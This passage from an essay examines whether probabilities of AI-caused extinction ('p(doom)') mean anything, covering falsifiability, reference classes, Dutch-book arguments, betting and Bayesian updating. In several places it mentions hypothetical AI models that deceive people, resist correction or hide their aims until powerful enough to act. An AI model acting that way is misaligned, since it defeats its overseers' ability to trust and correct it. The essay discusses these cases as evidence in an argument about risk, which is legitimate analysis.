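The rule cannot be applied to a single trial. "Suppose someone's P(doom) is 30 percent," the Cosmos Institute essay says. "What outcome would show this was wrong?" Neither survival nor extinction would, because the estimate gives survival a 70% chance and extinction a 30% chance. The essay contrasts this with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the registers would have shown his mistake. If an epidemiologist had said in early 2020 that COVID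 killed 10% of the people it infected, when the truth was nearer 1%, hospital data would soon have contradicted the claim.

The force of the objection depends on the number. By Popper's rule, a single outcome can refute a probability close to 0% or 100%. Humanity's survival would count heavily against Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999%, but the reported figure has no deadline, so the catastrophe could always come later. Extinction would count heavily against Yann LeCun's "below 0.01%", but no one would be left to observe it. A middling figure such as 30% is much harder to refute. If one person gives extinction by 2036 a probability of 30% and another gives it 1%, they give survival 70% and 99%. Survival would therefore favour the second person's estimate by a ratio of 99 to 70, or about 1.4. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should then give the second a credence of only 59%.

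The probability is also harder to refute than the prediction it is attached to. "AI will cause human extinction by 2036" is falsifiable, since survival would contradict it. Nate Soares's claim "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is falsifiable too, because building superintelligence and surviving would refute it. Popper liked bold claims of this kind, but if Soares is right, testing this one would kill the people who ran the test.

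Masrani objects to how people defend these numbers. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that experts saw about a one in two chance of AI outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001%. He then imagines a heckler insisting that the true chance is over a thousand times greater than one half, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed one. Masrani concludes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* that "any number at all can be made up and defended in this manner". This is a little unfair to Ord, who was reporting the view of a community of researchers, whose average would barely move if one person made up a number. But Masrani is right that an average of opinions contains no more information about AI than the reasons behind them.

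He writes that he still cares about the danger and thinks people need to act. He first thought they should do nothing, but changed his mind because that idea did not survive criticism from people who worry about AI. He would like people to argue about the reasons and leave out the probabilities.

### Prediction and prophecy

Popper made another argument relevant to AI in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He reasoned that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it, and anyone who could predict what people will come to know would know it already.

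David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, built on this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can know yet. A good explanation, in his sense, is hard to vary, meaning that changing any detail would spoil it. He mainly criticised the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given civilisation a 50% chance of surviving the 21st century. He argued that survival depends on whether people solve the problems that threaten civilisation, not on chance, and that no one can put odds on solutions that no one has thought of.

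*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* limits the argument to events that depend on future knowledge. Forecasts of volcanic eruptions or the return of Halley's comet are legitimate, because these events will happen whatever people learn about them. Thomas Malthus's forecast of mass starvation was not legitimate, because the outcome depended on what farmers and chemists would discover. Masrani puts forecasts of superintelligence in the same group as Malthus's.

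Ord answers that a risk is always relative to what people know at the time. If someone notices a frayed cable in a lift, there is a risk that the lift will fall. If an engineer then inspects the cable and finds it sound, the risk drops to zero, but that doesn't make the earlier concern a mistake. Masrani accepts the example, but he and Ord disagree about whether anyone can put a number on the risk when the missing knowledge is something people still have to create, rather than a fact about a cable.

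A probability can sometimes be useful even when the outcome depends on knowledge nobody has yet. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and companies use figures like this to decide what to fund before they know what the trials will reveal. However, drug companies have thousands of earlier trials to count, while someone estimating the chance that researchers will learn to control a superintelligence has to decide what to count.

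### The problem of choosing a comparison

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued that every interpretation of probability either meets the reference class problem in some form or avoids it by giving people almost no guidance about which probabilities to have. His argument applies to Bayesians as well as frequentists, even though a Bayesian can say that p(doom) is a degree of belief and so needs no series of cases.

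A Bayesian who thinks credences should follow the evidence must decide whether the figure for English people or the figure for people with tuberculosis matters more for John Smith, which is Venn's difficulty. A more permissive Bayesian may accept any credence that is consistent with the person's other credences. That avoids the difficulty, but then 10% is no better an answer than 90%.

Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, makes the same point about medicine. Another philosopher had suggested that doctors should treat a patient's probability of recovery as a credence, to avoid the problems of applying group statistics to one person. Devanesan replies that the hard part is deciding which facts should constrain the credence, and that renaming the probability doesn't help.

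The Cosmos Institute essay applies Hájek's argument to AI. Extinction by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, as a catastrophe that befalls a species, or as a transition to a new kind of intelligence. The essay doesn't give rates for these descriptions, but rough counts are enough to show that the rates differ widely.

| Class | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful new technologies | perhaps 50 since the steam engine, with no human extinctions | 0%, with an upper limit of about 6% per technology |
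| Mammal species | a typical species lasts about a million years | about 0.001% per decade |
| Other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* spread across the world | at least 4, including the Neanderthals, all now extinct | 100%, over thousands of years |

Each row has obvious faults. The zero in the first is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would have been left to record a human extinction. The second mostly reflects changes in climate and competition from other animals, which have little to do with AI. In the third, researchers still argue about how far *Homo sapiens* caused the extinctions, and a small change in which species are counted has a large effect on the rate. Including the seven other species of great ape, which have survived so far, lowers it from 4 in 4 to 4 in 11, or about 36%.

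The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This is sensible for insurance, but for AI the narrowest relevant class, superintelligent machines that people have built, is empty. His rule gives no guidance on which way to widen it.

Other critics compare AI forecasts with earlier forecasts, instead of comparing the events they predict. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) puts the fear of AI in a line of scientific-looking predictions of disaster. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) supported similar fears with a computer simulation. This class has an advantage over the religious prophecies that some critics cite, because a world famine would have left people alive to record that Ehrlich was right. His failure is therefore evidence about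 this style of forecasting. But before 2020, many scientists correctly expected a serious pandemic, and a class that included their warnings would have a better record.

A Bayesian can use several classes at once and weight them by relevance. Suppose someone combines the first two rows of the table, which contribute almost nothing, with the 36% from the wider version of the third. Their p(doom) is 3.6% if they give the third class a weight of 10%, and 18% if they give it 50%. This is reasonable, and more honest than choosing only one class, but the answer now depends almost entirely on the weights, and no record of past cases supplies them.

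The same problem can arise without any past cases, from how someone divides up the possibilities. *What are the odds?* (2025) gives an example in which doom occurs only if four safeguards all fail. A person who knows nothing about them gives each a 50% chance of failing, so the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The person then notices that one safeguard could succeed in two ways, one of which is impossible if the attempt to align the AI has already failed. If the person treats the two ways as equally likely, the safeguard's chance of success after that failure drops from 50% to 25%, and the probability of doom rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%.

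The paper argues that the person knows no more than before and has only described the possibilities in more detail. One could reply that noticing how one safeguard depends on another is a discovery, so the estimate should change. The paper also acknowledges that the rule of giving equal chances to possibilities one can't tell apart is controversial. Still, someone who divided the possibilities differently would get a different answer, and neither person could show the other to be wrong.

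Hájek's own proposal was to treat all probabilities as conditional. John Smith then has one probability of benefiting from Madeira given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and it is a mistake to ask for his probability with no conditions. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the real one, but John Smith still has the practical problem of deciding whether to go.

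The reference class problem is easier to handle when there are many predictions to check. In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) consider systems that predict outcomes for many people. Suppose two systems often disagree about how likely people are to repay a loan. An analyst can group the people to whom the first system gives the higher probability and wait to see how many repay. At least one system must be wrong about that group on average, and the analyst can correct it. Roth and Tolbert note that these methods still can't settle the probability for one individual. Extinction by AI is a single case, so an analyst has no group of outcomes to check the predictions against.

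### Testing the forecaster

A common reply to the falsificationist is that we can test a person's forecasts as a group even if we can't test them one at a time. The blogger Scott Alexander made 37 predictions for 2019 with 80% confidence, and 31 of them came true. Each was about a one-off event, and no single result could have shown that 80% was wrong. But if only 15 had come true, it would have been clear that he was overconfident.

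Masrani answers that these results are about Alexander. One could learn the same thing by asking him a few hundred pub quiz questions and how sure he was of each answer, and nobody would think that this revealed a probability belonging to the future. The Cosmos Institute essay adds that forecasters earn their reputations on questions with short deadlines and many precedents, so a good record on elections doesn't show that someone's p(doom) is reliable.

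The reply refutes the general claim that nobody can test probabilities for one-off events. Even von Mises might have been interested in Alexander's list, since "things Alexander says with 80% confidence" is a series in which successes can be counted. Masrani's answer doesn't change this, because people who use a forecast usually want to know how far to trust the forecaster, and they can judge that from the forecaster's record.

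A new kind of reference class problem remains. A p(doom) might be grouped with all of a forecaster's predictions, with those about technology, or with those about events that have never happened. The forecaster may have an excellent record in the first group, a poor one in the second and none in the third.

### Testing what comes before

The most useful reply is that a credence about the distant future commits its holder to other credences about the near future. Suppose someone has a p(doom) of 30%. They say it would rise to 50% if, within two years, researchers found a model that went on deceiving people despite every known method of training it not to. Otherwise it would fall to 20%. If x is their probability that researchers will find this, the rules of probability require that

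0.50x + 0.20(1 − x) = 0.30

so x must be one third. They have made a prediction that will come due in two years, and they have also promised to change their mind in a particular direction. Anyone who finds that every possible result raises their p(doom) has made a mistake, because the present figure has to be an average of the later ones.

The Cosmos Institute essay claims that no observation could settle a disagreement between a person who puts p(doom) at 95% and one who puts it at 50%. As an alternative to p(doom), it recommends studying claims that can fail, such as whether a certain kind of training produces deceptive behaviour, or whether models above some level of ability resist correction. But the results of such studies can also be evidence for or against a p(doom) estimate, provided that people say beforehand how each result would change their estimate. Few people who have published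 a figure have done this.

The essay's stronger objection, which experimentalists also make, is that no tested model connects such findings to the final probability. Two careful people may therefore agree on every laboratory result but disagree about how much each should affect that probability.

Intermediate tests also help only where rival views predict different things. If a pessimist gives some result a 60% chance and an optimist gives it 20%, and it happens, the likelihood ratio is 3 in the pessimist's favour. If both gave it 90%, the ratio is 1 and the result supports neither view over the other. On some important questions, the two sides do predict the same result. For example, an optimist expects advanced models to behave well in tests because their training has worked, while some pessimists expect the same good behaviour from a dangerous model because it would hide its aims until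 it was powerful enough to act on them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this kind of charge against Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky. They say the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. The three critics run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make the charge wrong.

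Yudkowsky has argued that it can be easier to predict where a process ends than how it gets there. Someone who plays chess against a strong computer can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Similarly, if an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a billion billion. In these examples, though, people are confident about the ending because of earlier tests on other atoms and in thousands of other games. People who can predict an ending can also usually predict some of what happens before it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month.

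The optimist is in much the same position. Few distinctive predictions about the next two years follow from the claim that AI will not kill everyone, and good behaviour in tests does not favour that claim over the view of a pessimist who also expected good behaviour. To distinguish between the two views, researchers would need a test on which a model that shares human aims would probably behave differently from one that only pretends to.

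## The Bayesian case for putting a number on a one-off event

In the early nineteenth century the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace gave odds on the mass of Saturn. His colleague Alexis Bouvard had calculated from decades of observations of Jupiter and Saturn that Saturn's mass is 1/3,512 of the Sun's. Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that it was "a bet of 11,000 against one" that this figure was within 1% of the truth. He would have won the bet, since the modern value is about 1/3,498, which differs from Bouvard's by 0.4%.

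Laplace calculated a probability of 11,327/11,328 that Bouvard's figure for Saturn's mass was within 1% of the true value. The blog post *Laplace the Bayesianista and the Mass of Saturn* reproduces his calculation. Saturn has only one mass, so the probability was a credence about a single physical fact, not a frequency across similar cases. Laplace thought this was almost equivalent to betting that another century of observations would not change Bouvard's result by as much as 1%. Nobody can look up Saturn's true mass, but later astronomers could check the second bet by measuring the mass again.

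An experimentalist can accept Laplace's reasoning because he had a long series of observations and Newton's theory of gravity. Bayesians go further: they think a person can properly state a credence about extinction by AI, even without a comparable series of observations or theory. Their main arguments date from the twentieth century and begin with what it means to believe something to a degree.

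### Beliefs as betting odds

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed in 1926 that we can measure how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they would bet on it. His essay appeared in 1931, after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a similar definition in lectures in Paris in 1935, as Galavotti recounts in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*.

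De Finetti's version uses a ticket that pays £1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person's probability for the event is the price at which they would be willing either to buy or to sell the ticket. Someone who thinks 30p is a fair price for a ticket on rain tomorrow gives rain a probability of 30%. They must be willing to do both at that price, because otherwise they could name too low a price as a buyer or too high a price as a seller.

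On this definition, an event doesn't need to belong to a series, because a person can price a ticket on anything. De Finetti concluded that no other kind of probability is real. In the preface to a 1974 book, he wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability with belief in fairies and witches. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes the preface in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*. De Finetti thought only the extent of a person's knowledge mattered, so it made no difference whether a list of digits was random or came from the decimal expansion of pi.

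The case for stating a p(doom) requires only that credences, or degrees of belief, are legitimate probabilities. A Bayesian can make that case and still accept that other probabilities are physical. The half-life of caesium-137, for example, seems to be a fact about caesium, whatever anyone believes about it.

### How inconsistent credences lead to a sure loss

Ramsey and de Finetti argued that even if a credence is only the price a person would put on a bet, that person's prices must be consistent with one another. This limits the numbers the person can assign.

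Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction before 2036 and an 80% chance to it not doing so. They would sell a ticket that pays £1 if the extinction happens for 10p, and a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't for 80p. A bookmaker who buys both for 90p is certain to collect £1, so the seller loses 10p whatever happens. If the probabilities were 10% and 95% instead, the bookmaker could sell them both tickets for £1.05 and pay back £1, leaving them 5p worse off. The bookmaker can't guarantee a profit in either way if the two prices add up to exactly £1.

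Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Dutch books can also expose mistakes that are harder to notice. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 10% by 2036 and 8% by 2100. They will buy a ticket on the earlier deadline for 10p and sell one on the later deadline for 8p, which leaves them 2p down. If extinction comes before 2036, both tickets win and the payments cancel. If it never comes, neither ticket wins. Either way, they are still 2p down. If it comes between the two dates, they also owe a pound.

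Anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is vulnerable to some set of bets like these. The mathematicians John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss for a person whose credences obey the rules. The argument depends on both results, because obeying the rules would have little point if people who did so could lose in the same way.

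The Dutch book argument is better read as revealing a contradiction than as a warning about losing money. The two tickets together are worth exactly £1, so someone who prices them at 90p has put two values on the same thing. Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes several objections that would be serious if the argument were about losing money. A person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. A confused bookmaker might also sell both tickets for 90p, giving the inconsistent person a sure profit.

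Real people may have no stable price at which they would bet. In titotal's example, American graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI changed enormously depending on how researchers asked. The graduates may have made up a number because they were asked for one.

The perfectly consistent reasoner in the theorems is also an ideal that no one can achieve, and people can only try to become less inconsistent. Some versions of the rules require a credence of 100% in every mathematical truth. Under these versions, a person who gives 10% to each possible value of an unknown digit of pi has broken the rules, and anyone who can calculate the digit can exploit that person. De Finetti treated uncertainty about such a digit as ordinary uncertainty. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, another leading Bayesian, did not accept that an uncalculated digit of e had a 10% chance of being a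 5.

### Arguments from choices, plausibility and accuracy

The statistician Leonard Savage based credences on choices in general, rather than on bets for money. Ramsey had already shown how this could work. Suppose someone values a holiday in Japan at 100, one in Wales at 40 and a week at home at 0. If they are indifferent between Wales for certain and a gamble that gives them Japan if it rains on Saturday and home if it doesn't, their credence in rain is (40 − 0) / (100 − 0), or 40%. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if they had one set of probabilities and chose the option with the best average result. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that they can rank any two options, which is hard when the options depend on the arrival of superintelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's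 *Interpretations of Probability* adds that the same preferences can be represented by numbers that are not probabilities, so Savage's theorem doesn't prove that a person's beliefs actually take the form of probabilities.

In 1946, the American physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability, apart from the choice of scale, without using bets or choices. He assumed that a single number can represent how plausible a claim is, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. He also assumed that two correct ways of calculating the same plausibility must agree. The LessWrong essay *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* objects that Cox's original theorem fails even for the roll of a six-sided die, because it needs a much richer set of possibilities, and that repaired versions need extra assumptions.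 Advocates of probability ranges reject Cox's assumption that one number is enough.

A more recent argument is about accuracy. The Brier score grades credences by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The person with 10% in doom and 80% in no doom would do better with 15% and 85%:

| Credences | Score if doom happens | Score if it doesn't |
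|---|---|---|
| 10% doom, 80% no doom | 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.450 | 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.050 |
| 15% doom, 85% no doom | 0.85² + 0.85² = 1.445 | 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 |

The improvement is small but guaranteed. De Finetti, Savage and others proved that such an improvement exists whenever credences break the rules of probability, and only then. This holds for the Brier score and for any other continuous scoring rule under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports an objection from the philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson that applies here. Suppose the person had good evidence for the 10%. They should then keep it and raise the 80% to 90%, but that change would make their score worse if doom happens, so it is not a guaranteed improvement. The guaranteed improvement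 instead raises their p(doom) from 10% to 15%, even though they have learned nothing about AI. A person can use the accuracy argument to find out that their two numbers conflict, but not which of them is wrong.

### Scott Alexander's defence

None of these theorems shows why anyone should share their credence with others. Scott Alexander gave a more practical defence in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which opens by comparing the chance that AI destroys humanity with the chances of a Mars landing by 2050 and a Biden victory in 2024.

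He begins by noting that everyone lets experts say people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. But reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, and the three are not equally unlikely. An expert could invent more phrases, but a percentage is simpler and clearer. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, another LessWrong essay, supports this with an example from Toby Ord. The UN's climate panel called a catastrophic release of methane from the sea floor "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring, but the panel's official definition of the phrase covers chances as high as 10%. The essay also compares credences with guesses about temperature. A person who can't tell whether a room is at 21 or 23 degrees can still be sure that it isn't at 15. This is true, but people can trust their sense of temperature partly because they have often compared it with a thermometer.

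Alexander then denies that a probability should indicate how much a person knows. Our credence in heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin that is biased in a direction we don't know. Similarly, he argues, "no" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which scientists have studied thoroughly, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. People who want to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

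A credence of 50% in heads can be correct both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias, but new evidence should affect the two differently. Suppose both coins land heads ten times in a row. Someone who is sure that the first coin is fair still gives it a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If they began by thinking every degree of bias in the second coin equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives it a chance of 11 in 12. A government that hears a researcher put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% therefore also needs to know how much that figure would move if it paid for another year of research.

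The most persuasive part of the essay concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, that number is useful in ways that an arbitrary figure such as 38% is not. Other good forecasters would give a similar number, it changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on Samotsvety's forecasts would make more money in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks the natural name for such a number is "the chance of the thing happening". For readers who object to the word "probability", he offers "shmrobability", and he puts his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

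This argument answers the objection that numbers for one-off events are meaningless. It gives weaker support to Alexander's 20%, because the useful properties of the 17% come from Samotsvety's record and from agreement among good forecasters. Calling both numbers shmrobabilities doesn't give the 20% those properties.

Some critics say people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. Alexander replies that a probability is the result of reasoning, and that quoting one is like reporting what an expert believes. His example is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who has put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 20%. Quoting Bengio, like saying that climatologists believe in global warming, is not an argument, but it indicates that a well-informed person has found some arguments convincing. The comparison would be stronger if AI researchers agreed as climatologists do, but Yann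 LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio, gave a figure below 0.01%.

Alexander finally considers whether AI is too poorly understood to assign probabilities to. He accepts that people should be less confident in their probabilities about AI than in those about elections. But he points out that nobody is completely ignorant. We know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He thinks a person who weighs such considerations will arrive at some probability and may as well state it.

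Alexander adds that someone with no knowledge should say 50%. This can't be a general rule, because it would assign 50% to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes: extinction by AI, a permanent loss of control that people survive, and neither of these. Someone who held those probabilities could be offered a set of bets that they would consider fair but that would lose money whatever happened. Alexander's larger point, that people who reject 50% must know something, doesn't depend on this rule.

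### Whether refusing to give a number means assuming zero

The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a stronger claim in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*. The essay defends charities that reduce the suffering of shrimp, but it also applies the reasoning to the risk of extinction. Everyone has to choose between goals that compete for money and attention. Chappell argues that people who refuse to estimate something because it "can't be precisely quantified" fall back on what appeals to them emotionally, and so give "precisely zero weight" to a cause without such appeal. He thinks a rough number is better, since zero is also an estimate and often a poor estimate.

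*Understanding Subjective Probabilities* describes the same mistake in arguments about risk. Someone says nobody can know the risk is 20%, then proceeds as if it were 0%. Chappell and the essay are right to criticise this, because not knowing the size of a risk doesn't justify assuming it is zero.

But many people who refuse to give a number don't make that mistake. Masrani and Nielsen both object to p(doom) figures but take the danger seriously. Similarly, most families who fitted smoke alarms could not have stated the annual chance of a house fire.

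A commenter on Chappell's post suggested it might be possible to prove that every set of decisions contains implicit numbers. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would cut the chance of a £10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If p is the chance of the disaster, the measure is worth p × 0.1 × £10 trillion on average, which exceeds its cost if p is above 0.1%. A government that decides purely on average costs and benefits and rejects the measure is treating the risk as below 0.1%, though not necessarily as zero. But governments also have other reasons for their decisions, such as fairness or a duty to protect people. Another commenter argued that a person can suspend judgement about the size of an effect and choose on grounds like these, and that this is compatible with the theorems about consistency.

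titotal made a different complaint in the comments, that a "quantified" analysis is often the same gut feeling with a number attached. Chappell replied that he also opposes blind trust in numbers, and that his target was the view that some things can't be quantified even in principle. That reply makes his position more reasonable, but it also removes most of its force against the experimentalists, who object to unsupported numbers and not to all numbers.

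### When evidence brings people together

A person who assigns 1% to doom and 99% to survival is consistent, and so is a person with the two figures reversed, so the sure-loss argument rules out neither. *Interpretations of Probability* calls de Finetti's kind of Bayesianism "permissive" because it allows beliefs that most people would call crazy, provided they fit together and change correctly with new evidence.

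Bayesians usually answer that people who start with different credences will come to agree as they see more evidence. De Finetti explained how this works when there are many trials. For example, two people might throw a drawing pin repeatedly to see how often it lands point up. Both think the order of the results doesn't matter, a condition de Finetti called exchangeability. One starts with a credence of 50% that the pin will land point up on the next throw, as if they had already seen it land point up once and point down once. The other starts with 80%, as if they had seen eight up and two down. If 600 of the next 1,000 throws land point up, their credences become 601/1,002 and 608/1,010, both about 60%. This is why Bayesians and frequentists tend to agree about insurance, where there are many similar cases to learn from.

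Human extinction can't be observed repeatedly, so people who start with different probabilities for it can only come to agree through indirect evidence. Suppose each of several findings is ten times as probable if extinction is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, each finding multiplies the odds of extinction by 10.

| Findings | Person who began at 1% | Person who began at 99% |
|---|---|---|
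| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 99.999% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 99.9999% |

Four findings, each ten times as probable if doom is coming as if it is not, would move an optimist from 1% to about 99%, and four equally strong findings against doom would move a pessimist from 99% to about 1%. About eight such findings against doom would bring even Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999% down to 50%. Only a credence of exactly 0% or 100% can never change. The findings have to be independent, so ten news stories about one experiment count as a single finding.

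If the likelihood ratio is 1, neither column of the table changes from its starting value. The optimist stays at 1% and the pessimist at 99%, however many such findings there are. Good behaviour in safety tests could be evidence of this kind, since both sides may predict it.

People who argue about AI often disagree about the likelihood ratio as well. Suppose researchers catch a model deceiving its users, and two people both had a p(doom) of 10% beforehand. One thinks such deception is ten times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't, and moves to 53%. The other is impressed that the researchers caught it, thinks this is twice as likely in a world where oversight works as in one heading for disaster, and moves to 5%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same fact, but their estimates now differ widely. Physicists mostly avoid this because they agree, from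 earlier work, on how an instrument behaves.

Evidence can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer if they aren't considering the right one. For example, physicists would have become surer of faster-than-light neutrinos with every run of the OPERA experiment, which had a loose cable, if they had considered only "relativity holds and our equipment works" and "neutrinos travel faster than light". They avoided this by allowing for a mistake that nobody had thought of.

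In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), Chappell writes that reasonable uncertainty should allow "at least a 1% chance" of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the prior for each is far below 1%, and that there was little evidence to raise it. Both positions are consistent with the rules of probability. The commenter's prior seems hard to defend because it gives a decade in which companies are trying to build superintelligence the same probability as any decade of the Middle Ages, but this criticism relies on knowledge of the world that those rules don't supply.

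### A bet that nobody can collect

Even if credences are betting odds, bets on the end of the world are a poor guide to how likely people think it is. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Even a sincere believer in doom has no reason to make such a bet, because it can win only when nobody is left to pay out and there is nothing to spend the money on.

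In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky found a way to bet on whether AI would end the world. Caplan, who doubted that it would, paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect or spend his winnings after the world had ended.

An outsider who knows only the terms of the bet can't tell whether Yudkowsky's p(doom) was high or whether he simply thought it a reasonable loan, because the probability at which the bet is fair depends on the interest rate. If p is the chance of doom by the deadline, Caplan can expect to receive $200 × (1 − p) for his $100. Ignoring interest, the bet is fair when p is 50%. If the $100 could instead earn 2% a year above inflation for 13 years, it would grow to $129, and the bet would be fair at a p of 35%.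 At 5% a year, it would grow to $189, and the bet would be fair at 6%.

Most published figures are even harder to detect in this way. For someone with a p(doom) of 10% over a decade, the fair repayment on $100, ignoring interest, is $100 / 0.9, or $111. The extra $11 is equivalent to about one percentage point of interest a year, and a lender might charge more than that for ordinary doubts about the borrower. With a p(doom) of 1% the fair repayment is $101.01, and with 0.01% it is $100.01, so a bet could hardly distinguish them. At the other extreme, someone with a p(doom) of 99% should be willing to promise $10,000 for $100 today, but few lenders would expect to be repaid, partly because a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment.

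Bayesians can reply that a credence is the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not anyone could settle it. This preserves the definition and the sure-loss argument, which requires only that the prices be inconsistent. But betting is also useful in practice because people can lose money on careless numbers, and they can't lose money on a bet that will never be settled.

### Consistent odds that were wrong

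Laplace gave odds on Jupiter's mass in the same passage as Saturn's. Bouvard had estimated it at 1/1,071 of the Sun's, and Laplace thought it a million to one that this was within 1% of the truth. The modern value is about 1/1,047, so Bouvard's estimate was off by more than 2%, outside Laplace's range. If the errors followed a normal distribution, odds of a million to one imply a standard deviation of about 0.2%, which puts the true mass about 11 standard deviations from Bouvard's figure. Laplace's formula measured the scatter in the observations and presumably did not account for some bias they shared.

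Laplace's million-to-one odds on Jupiter's mass were consistent, since he could have priced every bet on it without exposing himself to a sure loss. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that we should care less about consistency than about whether people's credences approach the truth and whether events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Consistency guarantees neither, and consistent people can't detect a failure by examining their own credences, because all of them expect to be well calibrated, "even the horrifically wrong ones".

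The theorems therefore apply to how a person's credences relate to each other. Someone who knows nothing about AI can tell that 10% for doom and 80% for no doom is a mistake, because the two should add up to 100%. To choose between 10% for doom and 90% for no doom, or the reverse, they would need evidence about AI or a reason to trust the person who gave the numbers. Of Alexander's arguments, the one about Samotsvety comes closest to giving such a reason, and it relies on the team's record of successful forecasts, not on a theorem.

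## The case for ranges instead of single numbers

An estimate of "10%" looks the same whether the person giving it has studied the question for years or made up the number a moment ago. Advocates of ranges accept that people have degrees of belief, but think a single number often misrepresents those beliefs. Their proposal resembles the experimentalist's demand for an error bar, but an error bar on the acceleration of gravity covers values that a better measurement might give. No instrument will ever measure the correct p(doom), so it is less clear what a range around 10% would cover.

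### What an error bar on a probability could mean

A bent coin has some long-run frequency of heads, and a person who doesn't know it can spread their credence over the possible values. Their credence in heads on the next toss is the average of these values, weighted by how probable they think each one is. In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who has seen three heads in a row reaches 80% for the next toss. If they keep only the 80% and discard the distribution, they can't work out what their credence should be after a fourth toss.

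Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Its average is a / (a + b). A trial in which the event happens adds 1 to a, and a trial in which it doesn't adds 1 to b, so a and b work roughly like counts of past cases. Suppose Ann and Ben both give an event a 10% chance, Ann with Beta(1, 9) and Ben with Beta(100, 900).

| | Ann, Beta(1, 9) | Ben, Beta(100, 900) |
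|---|---|---|
| Credence that the event happens on the next trial | 10% | 10% |
| Range that contains 95% of the distribution | 0.3% to 34% | 8% to 12% |
| Credence after one trial without the event | 1/11, or 9.1% | 100/1,001, or 9.99% |
| Credence after one trial with the event | 2/11, or 18.2% | 101/1,001, or 10.1% |
| Credence after 100 trials without the event | 1/110, or 0.9% | 100/1,100, or 9.1% |

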